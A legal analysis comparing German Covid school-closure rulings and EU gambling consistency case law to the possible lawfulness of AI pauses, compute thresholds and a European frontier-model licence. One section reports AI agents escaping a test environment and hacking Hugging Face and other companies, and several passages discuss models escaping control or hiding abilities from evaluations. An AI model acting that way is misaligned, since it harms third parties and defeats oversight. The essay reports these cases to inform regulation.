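In spring 2021 Germany closed schools in areas with many Covid-19 infections, although pupils could have taken regular tests instead. The Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether parliament could close schools when nobody knew how well testing would work. It deferred to parliament almost as much as EU judges defer to the EU institutions under the manifest-error standard. But it held that this deference shrinks the longer a measure lasts, which makes the case useful for thinking about a pause in AI development.

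### The rule and its thresholds

The closures belonged to the "federal emergency brake", a package that also included curfews and limits on private meetings. The restrictions applied automatically in each district or city, depending on its seven-day incidence, meaning the number of new infections per 100,000 inhabitants within a week. Brandner, Jacobi and colleagues (2021), in *Antrag auf abstrakte Normenkontrolle beim Bundesverfassungsgericht*, a motion against the law by members of the opposition party AfD, reproduce the rules for schools:

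| Seven-day incidence | Rule for schools |
|---|---|
| Any level | Lessons only with hygiene rules and two tests a week for pupils and teachers |
| Above 100 on three consecutive days | Pupils alternate between school and home |
| Above 165 on three consecutive days | No classroom lessons |
| Below 165 on five consecutive working days | The ban on classroom lessons ends |

The law took effect on 23 April 2021 and was due to expire on 30 June at the latest, just under ten weeks later.

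The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) explained in a companion order on curfews and private meetings that parliament chose the incidence because it gave the earliest warning of rising infections and the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, published it daily. Brandner and colleagues objected that the incidence was too crude to show that a particular restriction was necessary in a particular place. The court left the choice of indicator and threshold to parliament.

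Two families challenged the school closures. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal pandemic emergency brake II (school closures)* (2021) recognized for the first time that children have a constitutional right to school education, but unanimously rejected their complaints.

### Why testing failed as an alternative

The judges sent expert bodies a long list of questions, including what closures did to children, how much open schools spread the virus and how well twice-weekly tests worked. Where data were missing, they asked whether this was because the virus was unpredictable or because of something that could have been fixed. They received 18 statements from epidemiologists, paediatricians, child psychiatrists, education researchers and others.

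The closures easily passed the early stages of the test. Their aims, protecting life and health and keeping hospitals working, were legitimate. Closure was suitable because it could help achieve them. Schools may not have been driving the pandemic, but pupils could catch the virus there and take it home, so parliament's assumption that open schools added to the danger was tenable.

At the necessity stage, the families argued for keeping schools open with two tests a week and hygiene rules. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed that this would burden pupils less. But a milder measure counts only if it is clearly established that it would be equally effective, and the judges did not find the evidence clear enough:

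- Only one group, statisticians at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, thought that open schools with tests and hygiene rules would curb infections better than closure.
- Other experts pointed out that only closure could prevent further infections at school with certainty, and that open schools would at least need PCR tests, which a laboratory has to process.
- The virology institute at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, considered PCR testing at all schools impossible because there was not enough capacity.

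The families had to show clearly that tests would work at least as well as closure, or E(tests) ≥ E(closure) in the earlier notation. A 60% chance of this would not have been enough. The families also suggested stricter rules for workplaces and special protection for vulnerable people. These proposals failed partly under the third-party condition, because they would have shifted the burden to others.

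The court's reasoning about tests is open to criticism. The court stressed that no other expert body thought open schools with tests were clearly better than closure, but the families' argument only required them to be as good. It also gave a lot of weight to certainty about infections at school, although the aim was to reduce infections in the whole population. Tests at school can find infections that would otherwise go unnoticed and spread at home, and that benefit is lost when schools close.

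*Kinder SARS COV 2 Pandemie Deutschland*, an article in the journal of Hesse's medical association, criticizes the court's procedure. The Charité institute submitted its statement well after the court's deadline and after all the other experts had submitted theirs. The judges then relied on that statement, without holding an oral hearing, to reject measures that many medical societies and the EU's disease control agency considered practicable and safe.

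A late statement could matter this much because of the standard of proof. If a challenger has to show clearly that an alternative is equally effective, one credible expert body that disagrees may be enough to defeat it. AI experts disagree a lot about how far to trust evaluations, so a developer would find this standard very hard to meet.

### Three levels of review

The court's approach to uncertain forecasts goes back to its 1979 Co-determination judgment, which the legal publisher Haufe reproduces. A 1976 law had given employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers. Its effects on business were uncertain when nine companies and 29 employers' associations challenged it.

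The court held that uncertainty about a law's effects does not stop parliament from passing it, even if the law is far-reaching. But uncertainty does not exempt the law from review either. Every forecast contains a judgment of probability, and parliament can and must show what that judgment rests on. The court then sorted its earlier decisions into three levels of review:

| Level | What the court asks | Examples from earlier cases |
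|---|---|---|
| Evident error | Is the forecast obviously wrong? | The 1973 case on the treaty with East Germany |
| Tenability | Could parliament reasonably make this forecast with the information it had? | Cases on flour mills, 1968 and 1975 |
| Full review | Do the judges themselves find the forecast convincing? | Pharmacies, 1958; abortion, 1975; life imprisonment, 1977 |

The level of review depends on the nature of the subject, how reliably anyone can judge it, and the importance of the rights and interests at stake. Under the 2021 orders, a severe restriction can also narrow parliament's margin. In the co-determination case, the court found parliament's forecast tenable and upheld the law.

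In the school case, these factors conflicted. The closures seriously restricted an important right, which called for stricter review, and the court does not normally let a government resolve factual doubts against the people whose rights it restricts. But the closures were meant to save lives, and in April 2021 scientists could not yet measure the effects of individual restrictions. The court held that a tenable forecast is enough in that situation.

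The companion order gives a democratic reason for this. Somebody has to resolve conflicts between very important interests before the facts are known, and the constitution leaves that to parliament because voters elect it. EU judges, by contrast, mostly defer because they are no better than the regulator at assessing complex science. The German court's democratic reason would give much less support to an agency that ordered an AI pause on its own under a vague statute.

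A pause that parliament enacted would probably face tenability review as well, because the subject is complex, reliable predictions are scarce, and the government would be trying to protect lives. Developers would also have a weaker right than schoolchildren. In the Co-determination judgment, the court gave property especially strong protection where it secures an individual's personal freedom, and gave parliament more room to regulate it where other people depend on how the owner uses it. Shares in a large AI company are much closer to the second kind. The government would still have to disclose the basis for its forecast, so it could not simply point out that some experts are worried.

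### The safeguards that counted in the balance

At the balancing stage, the court looked at all the closures since March 2020, because the harm to children accumulates. The president of the German Teachers' Association estimated in May 2021 that each pupil had missed 350 to 800 hours of classroom lessons, or about half a school year on average. Primary school children and children from disadvantaged families suffered most. Michael, a legal scholar, notes that the interests in conflict over school closures were quite unlike those in other Covid measures. Children rarely became seriously ill, so they bore a heavy burden mainly to protect other people.

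Against this, the virus was spreading exponentially. On 22 April 2021, 5,049 Covid patients were in intensive care, and only 6.9% of the population had received two doses of a vaccine. The court found the balance acceptable largely because the law and other state measures limited the burden on pupils:

- Schools closed only where infections were high, and at a threshold of 165, while many other meeting places closed at 100.
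- The Länder, Germany's states, could exempt final-year classes and special needs schools, and could offer emergency childcare.
- The Länder had to provide distance learning wherever possible. Pupils could demand it if their school offered no significant amount and no major obstacle stood in the way.
- The federal government had provided €1.5 billion for digital learning and was funding a study of how well the protective measures worked.
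- The law expired after a short time.

An AI law could copy the graduated thresholds by requiring evaluations at all times, restricting deployment when models reach a certain level of capability, and pausing development only at a higher one. A court could then see that parliament had tried milder measures first. A government would also be unable to treat a fourth consecutive three-month pause as a burden of only three months, given the Constitutional Court's view of cumulative harm.

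A developer under a pause would have no obvious equivalent of distance learning, although letting it continue safety research and serve existing customers would have a similar purpose. On the other hand, a pause would burden the companies that create the risk, and they have a weaker claim to be spared than children who bore school closures to protect others.

### How deference shrinks

The court judges a law by the information available when parliament passed it. A tenable forecast that turns out to be wrong does not make the law invalid from the start. But the law can become unconstitutional later if parliament's assumptions no longer hold.

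A legislature that acts on uncertain facts must therefore monitor what happens, ensure that research into its assumptions continues, and amend the law if there is reason to fear that it is becoming unconstitutional. The longer a severe measure lasts, the stronger the evidence for it must be, and the less parliament may rely on its initial assumptions when it could have learned more.

How remaining uncertainty affects the balance depends heavily on its cause. If researchers have tried to answer the question and could not, the restriction may continue. But if nobody could collect the data because the state never authorized it in an area it controls, such as its own schools, the interests of the people under restriction count for more. They also count for more if the state neglects obvious precautions that would have made milder measures possible. For schools, the court mentioned better ventilation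 and digital teaching as precautions that would be considered in any future case.

A government can reject a milder measure because it is expensive for the state, but this argument also weakens over time if the government keeps passing up chances to find out whether the measure works.

A restriction is harder to justify if the state failed to look for milder measures, but that failure doesn't automatically end the restriction. The court said the state may not tolerate great dangers to life just because it neglected to look for alternatives.

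By April 2021 the pandemic had lasted more than a year, but the experts' statements suggested that nobody had collected good data on milder forms of infection control in schools. The court acknowledged this but excused it, because the government had commissioned research and new studies could hardly have produced results in the few weeks the law was in force. The court also thought that a fixed expiry date is usually a far better safeguard than monitoring, because parliament must examine the facts and vote again to keep the restriction.

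### Does the necessity stage still do anything?

Thurau (2021), writing for the broadcaster DW, concluded that the decision gave lawmakers more leeway in fighting the pandemic. One objection is that this leeway is so wide that the necessity stage no longer constrains them.

The court deferred to parliament twice, accepting as tenable both its view of the danger and its view that tests would work less well than closures. But a strict measure usually seems more certain to reduce a risk than a mild one, so a legislature can almost always hold a tenable view that the mild one would be less effective. If such a view is enough to satisfy the necessity stage, that stage removes only restrictions that add no protection, and a government could defend almost any AI pause by saying that evaluations might miss something.

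The best reply is that the court moved much of its scrutiny to the balancing stage and spread it over time. Doubts about testing can justify closing schools for ten weeks in an emergency, but they are a much weaker reason a year later if the government has done nothing to resolve them. This seems sensible, because at the start neither judges nor parliament have the evidence, and the government is usually best placed to produce it.

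But the school case doesn't show that this control works. The court published both orders on 30 November 2021, five months after the emergency brake expired. By then some regions had more than 1,000 weekly infections per 100,000 people, according to Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *final decisions on the federal emergency brake* (2021), and politicians were still reluctant to order another national lockdown. The judges never had to decide whether a closure had lasted too long for parliament to keep relying on its original forecast. They were also lenient about the missing school data.

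A long AI pause would test the German approach. The AI Futures Project's version has no set length, so it could still be in force when a court ruled on it. Developers could argue that the government had wasted the time, and a court following the German approach would have to take this seriously. The rule against tolerating great dangers to life would probably still keep judges from ending a pause while a catastrophe remained plausible, but they might find it easier to reject the government's excuses for not using alternatives. For example, a government that had not seriously studied audits in two years could hardly dismiss them as too expensive.

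### Evaluations compared with tests

Evaluations would play roughly the same role in an AI case as rapid tests did in the school case. Both let an activity continue while someone looks for dangerous instances, and both can miss some. In the companion order, the court found masks and distancing less effective than a limit on meetings, partly because people might not follow the rules correctly. A government could make the same argument about audits that depend on developers' cooperation.

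The analogy to AI is weakest on measurement, because officials counted infections every day. The incidence was only an indicator of the harm parliament wanted to prevent, but hospital admissions and deaths followed within weeks, so experts could check how well the incidence predicted them. If parliament had set the threshold badly, it could have found out fairly soon.

Catastrophic AI risk has no such measure. A law could start a pause when models reached a certain benchmark score, or when AI had sped up AI research by a certain amount. Either trigger could be public and automatic, like the incidence, but nobody could check it against past AI catastrophes, because there have been none. A court might accept such a trigger as tenable, but parliament would have very little basis for choosing one level over another, and might not learn of a mistake in time.

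Missed cases may also be harder to catch by retesting, and more harmful, with AI models than with pupils. Suppose that a rapid test misses 3 in 10 infectious pupils. If each test is independent of the last, two tests miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Independence is an optimistic assumption even for pupils, and far more so for AI models. An evaluation that misses a hidden ability once may miss it every time, so repeating it could leave the miss rate at 30%. An infectious pupil whom the tests miss may infect a few people, whose cases appear in the following weeks' figures, but a dangerous model that passes its evaluation might cause irreversible harm before anyone notices.

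Closing schools also had a much clearer effect than an AI pause would. It certainly prevented infections in the classroom, while a pause in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. The school closures also had a foreseeable end. Vaccination had already begun, and parliament had to expect that, unless something unforeseen happened, the closures would gradually lose their justification once the state had offered every eligible person a vaccine. An AI pause might end when safety research succeeded or governments reached an international agreement, but neither has a timetable.

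A German court would therefore probably uphold a pause at first, since developers could not clearly establish that evaluations work as well as a pause. The government would have more trouble with its duty to monitor. With no equivalent of an infection count to track, it would have to study the evaluations themselves. It could give evaluators models with deliberately hidden dangerous abilities and record how many of those abilities they found. A government could start such studies on the first day of a pause, and the longer it delayed them, the harder it would be to argue that nobody knows whether evaluations work.

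## Gambling monopolies and AI rules that leave gaps

The school case depended on how well a milder measure would have worked. A restriction can also fail if the government allows another activity that does the same harm, because the restriction may then achieve very little and judges may question its real purpose. EU law addresses this at the suitability stage, through the consistency requirement. The Court of Justice developed the requirement mainly in gambling disputes, because governments that want to limit gambling often make money from it too.

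### Italy's interest in betting

The Court was fairly lenient about gambling laws at first. In *Schindler* (1994), it accepted a ban on large lotteries even though football pools and bingo stayed legal. In *Zenatti* (1999), it added that a restriction must aim for a genuine reduction in gambling opportunities, and that raising money for social causes could only be a side benefit.

*Gambelli* (European Court of Justice, 2003) made this much more demanding. Italian prosecutors had charged Piergiorgio Gambelli and 137 others over a network of agencies that sent customers' bets over the internet to Stanley, a licensed bookmaker in Liverpool. Italian law allowed only licence holders to take sports bets, and others could be imprisoned for it. Italy said it wanted to reduce opportunities to gamble, but the Italian court that referred the case reported that the state was greatly expanding betting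 to raise revenue, and that parliament had tightened the law mainly to protect a group of private betting businesses.

The Court held that restrictions must limit betting "in a consistent and systematic manner". A state that encourages betting to raise public revenue cannot justify restrictions by citing the need to reduce betting. The gap counted against the law's suitability because an Italian who could not bet with Stanley could still bet with a licensed Italian operator, so the law might shift bets between operators without reducing them. The Court left the final decision to the Italian judges.

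The inconsistency undermined only that one aim. Promoting licensed betting does not conflict with fighting fraud, so the Court asked separately whether Italy had gone further than necessary to fight fraud. Italy had done so, for instance, by making it practically impossible for listed companies to get licences, although there were other ways to check their accounts. Judges therefore have to consider whether a gap undermines each of the government's aims.

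### Dental clinics and group practices

Hartlauer, a German company, applied to open dental clinics in Vienna and Wels, Austria. New clinics needed a permit, which officials refused because they thought existing dentists met the need. Dentists could set up a group practice of any size without a permit. Austria argued that the permits helped it plan care across the country and protect the finances of the social security system.

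In *Hartlauer* (European Court of Justice, 2009), the judges compared dental clinics with group practices. Both could have similar premises, equipment and numbers of dentists, both generally offered the same services, and many patients would not notice a difference. Dentists were partners in a group practice and employees in a clinic, but nothing showed that this affected care. A new group practice could therefore take patients from existing dentists just as a clinic could, and Austria could not explain why only clinics would strain public finances. The Court concluded that the permit system was suited to neither aim. It also objected that officials had too much discretion, since in Upper Austria they judged the need for a clinic by asking dentists who might have to compete with it.

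The Court did not ask how many group practices had opened. If only a few had, the permits might still have limited the supply of dental care, which would normally be enough for suitability. The ruling makes more sense if an unexplained gap is also evidence about motive. The Court said that a law is suitable only if it "genuinely reflects a concern" to attain its aim, and a government that really wanted to control the supply of dentists would probably have noticed the group practices.

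### The German betting monopoly

Germany's Länder had public monopolies on lotteries and most sports betting, which they defended as a way to prevent addiction. Licensed private companies could run casinos, gaming machines and horse-race betting. The Court ruled on this arrangement in *Stoß* (European Court of Justice, 2010) and *Carmen Media* (European Court of Justice, 2010).

The Court of Justice accepted that different games could have different regimes, because games differ in their stakes, their speed and whether players have to turn up in person. It objected to how the authorities treated games other than sports betting. According to the German courts, casino games and gaming machines were more addictive than sports betting, yet the number of casinos had risen from 66 to 81 between 2000 and 2006, and the authorities had recently relaxed the rules on machines. In the *Stoß* cases, the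 monopoly holder also advertised its lotteries heavily and stressed the good causes they funded.

The Court held that, on these findings, German judges could conclude that the monopoly was no longer an effective way to fight addiction. Germany's gap was worse than Austria's in one respect, since the state was expanding the more dangerous activity while restricting the less dangerous one. It made no difference that the Länder regulated betting while federal authorities regulated some of the other games, because the two had to coordinate.

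The Court allowed a monopoly to advertise enough to draw players away from illegal games, but not to try to make people gamble more.

### Gaps that the Court has accepted

*Carmen Media* also shows how a partial restriction can be justified. Germany had banned gambling on the internet while allowing it through traditional channels. The Court thought this could be suitable in principle because online gambling carries more risk. It is always available, and people do it alone, anonymously and without anyone to restrain them. The Court also found a one-year exception for online lottery businesses acceptable because it was short, gave companies time to adapt, and came with limits on stakes and protection for minors.

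In the later *Digibet* case, one Land, Schleswig-Holstein, had temporarily adopted more liberal gambling rules than the others. In an article published by IMGL (2023), an association of gambling lawyers, Arendts explains that the Court accepted the stricter rules elsewhere because the exception had lasted less than 14 months and covered a single Land. Arendts regrets that the Court did not develop more practicable criteria for proportionality. The complaint is fair, since it is hard to tell from the ruling whether the Court would have accepted an exception that lasted three years or covered four Länder.

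An EU ban on flavoured cigarettes and rolling tobacco left a longer gap. It applied from May 2016 to products with less than 3% of sales in their category, but only from May 2020 to the rest. The most popular flavours thus stayed on sale longest, which is hard to justify on health grounds alone. The European Court of Justice still upheld the ban in 2019, but judges review EU laws more leniently, and the gap had a fixed end.

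The Court restated these limits in *Online games of chance* (European Court of Justice, 2026). A gambler in Germany wanted back the money he had lost on two Maltese companies' websites between 2019 and 2021. During that time, Germany banned online slot machines but allowed online sports betting. It replaced the general ban with a licensing system in July 2021. The Court held that neither the partial ban nor the later reform showed that the earlier policy was inconsistent. By the same reasoning, a government that replaced an AI pause with licences would not be admitting that the pause had been unlawful.

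Evasion is also different from a gap that the government creates. In *Stoß*, the Court held that the monopoly was not unlawful merely because foreign websites ignored it, even though the authorities would find them hard to control. This would help a government if some AI activity moved abroad to avoid its rules, at least against a charge of inconsistency.

### When a gap defeats an AI rule

The consistency requirement does not bind American legislatures, but its main question is useful for any AI rule, namely whether a model the rule does not cover can carry the same risk as one it covers.

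Suppose that a rule covers models that create a risk R_in and leaves out models that create a risk R_out. It removes a share p of the covered risk. It also leads people to build or use more models outside the rule, which adds a risk S. The remaining risk is

(1 − p) × R_in + R_out + S.

The rule reduces the total risk if p × R_in > S, but the remaining risk may still be too high. In an invented example, the risk the rule covers (R_in) is 9 in 1,000 a year and the risk it doesn't cover (R_out) is 1 in 1,000. A pause removes all the covered risk (p = 1) but adds 3 in 1,000 (S) because companies get more out of smaller models. The total falls from 10 to 4 in 1,000, which is a large improvement but still too high for a government that tolerates only 2 in 1,000. Making the pause stricter for the models it already covers would not help.

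### Compute and revenue thresholds

Most frontier AI rules use training compute to decide which models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra safety duties for its provider. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold at 10^26. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum) compares SB 53 with the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress that uses the same compute threshold but adds a revenue test. Anthropic (2026) proposed its own thresholds in June.

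| Rule | Compute threshold | Revenue or spending threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the fullest duties only |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million, for any frontier duties |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion |

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be above the EU's threshold but below California's. Each government may choose its own level of protection, so this difference is not an inconsistency. A threshold is a problem when it leaves out models that are dangerous by the government's own standards.

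Compute is a reasonable but imperfect guide to risk. More compute generally makes a model more capable, but developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less of it. DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations, falls below every threshold in the table. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may come to need less compute to train, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

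Revenue is a worse guide. It gives some indication of how many people use a company's models, and so of the scale of possible misuse, but very little indication of what the models can do. A well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything could train the most capable model and still fall outside the federal draft. Under SB 53, it would be exempt from the fullest duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Anthropic's alternative test of research spending mostly closes this gap, since such a laboratory would probably spend more than $1 billion a year, but it would miss a company that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

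### A small model trained on a large one's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can pick up some of the larger one's abilities without anyone repeating the original training.

A rough calculation shows how such a model can stay below the thresholds. Training takes about 6 operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a piece of text, often part of a word). Generating text takes about 2. In an invented example, a leading company trains a large model with 1 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens:

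6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 operations.

This is above every threshold. A start-up with revenue of $20 million then pays for access to the large model and has it write 1 trillion tokens of worked answers. It adds these to other data and trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens in all:

- generating the answers: 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 operations
- training the small model: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 5.4 × 10^24 operations.

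The total is 7.4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the 10^25 threshold even if the start-up counts the computation that produced the answers, as the recitals to the AI Act suggest it should. The small model would exceed the threshold only if the 3 × 10^26 operations that went into the large model also counted. The start-up is also far too small to be covered by Anthropic's proposal. If the leading company had made the small model itself and offered it to customers, Anthropic's proposed risk reports would have covered it, because they extend to all models that a covered developer serves externally.

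Whether this gap defeats the aim depends on what the small model can do. Suppose officials test how much models help with making biological weapons and consider any score above 60 dangerous. The large model scores 85. If the small one scores 40, the threshold has separated a dangerous model from a safe one. If it scores 70, it is in the same position as the Austrian group practices, since officials would consider it dangerous even though it scores below the large model. It may even be the riskier of the two in practice, because the rules would require safeguards from the leading company but not from the start-up.

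Whether a threshold works can also depend on the risk. A small model trained on a narrow set of answers might come close to a large one at a particular biology task but be much worse at AI research. The same threshold could then fail to protect against biological weapons but still work against AI that speeds up AI development.

A legislature could narrow the gap by covering any model trained largely on a covered model's outputs. The law would have to set a minimum amount of such text, because AI-written text is widespread online and ends up in most training data. Anthropic's framework would also create channels for developers to report distillation attacks, which are attempts to copy a model by training on its outputs without permission. These reports would help officials find some of the copies, but the framework does not apply its testing duties to them.

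### Internal, research and military use

Releasing a model changes who can use it, not how capable it is. Rules that apply only on release therefore make sense if the danger comes from customers, but they leave a serious gap if it comes from the model escaping human control or from the developer using it to build a stronger one. Such rules might even give the developer a reason to keep its most capable model to itself.

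In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that the government should be able to block their release. An aircraft in its hangar endangers hardly anyone, but a developer can use an unreleased model for automated research, one of the four risks he listed, which could accelerate the other three. His November outline extended the proposed power to internal training and use, which closed much of this gap.

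Other rules already cover more than the release of models. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they make decisions about internal use. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a federal bill from July, defines catastrophic risk to include harm from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it. Anthropic's framework would require risk reports to cover internally used models that are substantially riskier than the released ones, but the remedies it lists mostly concern deployment.

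The AI Act has wider exemptions. It does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or generally to research and testing before a model reaches the market. A research model usually has few users, so it creates less risk of misuse than a public one, but it could be just as hard to control, and someone could steal it. The exemption would therefore be easy to defend in a law against misuse but much harder to defend in a pause meant to prevent loss of control, because there the research itself creates the danger.

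The Act also leaves out AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These can carry the same risk as civilian systems, and perhaps a greater one if they control weapons. The EU has a better justification for this gap than Germany had in *Carmen Media*, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU could not have chosen to regulate everything.

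A member state would have no such excuse for its own law. If it paused civilian frontier models because nobody could control them, while its defence ministry paid for a larger one, it would resemble Italy restricting private betting while expanding licensed betting. It could argue that soldiers guard their models better, or that it needs the model to deter an enemy. Better security would be relevant to the risk. Deterrence might be a good reason to build the model, but it would not make the model easier to control.

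### Thresholds as cheap filters

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the thresholds only decide which models deserve a closer look. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training starts, and officials can check the figure against the company's chips. Nobody has to run expensive tests on thousands of harmless models. A capability threshold would follow the risk more closely, and *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (King & Spalding) describes one in Mark Warner's Senate bill, the Secure AI Act. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether it crosses that kind of threshold, and a test can miss a hidden ability.

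Governments can also update thresholds. The AI Act allows the European Commission to change the compute figure and to designate individual models below it as posing systemic risk. SB 53 requires regular recommendations on whether to change its definitions, the federal draft would require them every year from 2028, and Anthropic wants an agency to review its criteria at least annually. The ability to update is a good defence under the Court's case law, because the Court tolerates gaps that are temporary or follow the risk at least roughly. The power to designate smaller models is probably more useful than the annual reviews, since a distilled model could appear and spread within months.

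The defence works better for audits than for a pause. In *Stoß*, the Court said that only a particularly high level of protection can justify a measure as restrictive as a monopoly, and that the rules governing the monopoly must pursue that level consistently. A government defending a pause would probably have to meet a similar standard.

A pause also gives companies much more reason to exploit the gap than an audit law does. Few companies will redesign a model to stay under 10^25 operations if crossing that line only means publishing a report and admitting an auditor, but if crossing it is illegal, they will put their best researchers to work on what they can do with 9 × 10^24. The same threshold could therefore be good enough for an audit law but let companies defeat the aim of a pause. Scher and colleagues partly anticipate this, since the international halt they propose would also monitor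 smaller training runs and restrict some research.

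## A European licence for frontier models and the rights it would burden

The EU has no licence for frontier models. Under the AI Act, a developer has to tell the European Commission about a large model but needs no permission to train or release it. A licence would make permission compulsory, and a developer challenging one would probably begin by listing the powers the Commission already has.

### Duties and powers under the AI Act

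The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", which are mostly those above the compute threshold. Under *Article 52* (European Commission), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission should therefore often hear about a model before training ends. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold.

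The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces the main duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware against attackers.

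These duties have applied since August 2025, and most of the developers concerned have signed a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the signatories' promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. This is already rather like a licensing decision, except that the developer makes it.

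The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets it demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including the weights and source code. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing. *Article 93* (European Commission) lets it request safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It may also request under this article that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

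A developer that refuses such a request can be fined. The maximum under *Article 101* (European Commission) is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. The Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over these fines and may cancel, reduce or increase them. The article gives it no such power over an order to withdraw a model, which judges would probably review only for manifest error. They would therefore scrutinise the fine more closely than the withdrawal order, even if losing the European market cost the developer far more.

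The implementing regulation also gives the Commission a power close to refusing a licence. Even before opening proceedings, the Commission may order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. A developer could object that this power belongs in the Act itself. The Act lets the Commission adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings, and a ban on selling a model goes well beyond those. The Charter requires a proper legal basis for any limit on a right, so this objection could succeed even if the ban were sensible.

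The access powers partly give EU judges the kind of independent science they had in the pesticide cases. The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, also has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, though the panel had only recently met for the first time when enforcement began, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

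### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic said some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. The Commission was in talks with both developers by the end of the month, as Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

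OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office thought the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In its first requests to leading developers, the office asked about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

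The companies' best defence is probably the research exemption. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market or into service, and both incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the Act applies. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether to extend the Act to technology still in testing.

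People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 supports this reading because it covers risks from a model's development. But Article 55 applies only if the model falls under the Act, and the exemption may exclude the model.

Pistillo, writing before the incidents, offers a more promising argument. He reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, even internal deployment. On this reading, a developer whose staff already use a model for everyday work has put it into service and can no longer rely on the exemption. The Commission has taken a similar view of part of the question. The Act's recitals make an exception for models used in purely internal processes, and *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (European Commission, 2024) explains that models with systemic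 risk do not qualify for it. Pistillo's argument may still fail if a company uses its newest model only in California, because the Act defines putting into service as supply for use "in the Union".

Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. This seems to refer to tests that a developer deliberately runs in those conditions, not to an agent escaping and breaking into another company's servers.

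The strength of the exemption as a defence may therefore depend on whether the model was already on sale when the test went wrong. If it was, the defence is weak on the exemption's wording, but if the model had only been used for tests, the defence is strong and the Act has a gap at the stage when the harm occurred.

### What a licence would change

Suppose the EU required one licence to train a model above the compute threshold and another to release it. The Commission can already get most of the information that a licensing office would need. The main changes would be that training and release would be prohibited until licensed, and that the rules would apply before training began.

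| | AI Act | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Officials have not finished their review | The developer may go ahead | The developer must wait |
| Grounds for stopping a model | An apparent breach of the Act, or serious concern about a risk | The developer has not shown that it meets the criteria |
| Training and testing before release | Largely exempt | Covered by the training licence |

The change of default matters only when officials do not finish a review before the planned release date. In a hypothetical example, they miss that date for 20 of every 100 models, and one of those 20 is dangerous. The AI Act would let the dangerous model onto the market unreviewed. A licence would stop it but would also delay 19 safe models. That delay is probably justified if the dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, but probably not if it would only give customers somewhat more help with fraud. The EU could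 also reduce the number of unfinished reviews by hiring more evaluators, which would burden developers much less than either default.

As a milder alternative, a developer could propose a compulsory notice period of 60 days before a release, during which the Commission could object. This would work as well as a licence whenever officials met the deadline. The government would have to make the awkward argument that its own officials would often miss it.

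### Business and property

Article 16 of the Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business, and its wording does not limit that freedom to European companies. It covers carrying on a commercial activity and choosing contracts and partners, so requiring a licence clearly interferes with it. However, the Court of Justice reviews such interference leniently, as it did in *Sky Österreich* in 2013.

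Sky had bought the exclusive rights to broadcast Europa League football in Austria. EU law let other broadcasters show short extracts in their news programmes and pay only the extra cost of access to Sky's signal, which was nothing. Sky wanted them to contribute to what it had paid for the rights. The Court said that public authorities may limit economic activity in many ways in the public interest, and that this affects how strictly judges apply the proportionality test. It still considered Sky's alternative, and found that higher payments would have burdened Sky less but might have deterred some broadcasters from showing the extracts, leaving the public less well informed. The rule's limits, such as a maximum length for the extracts, also counted in its favour at the balancing stage.

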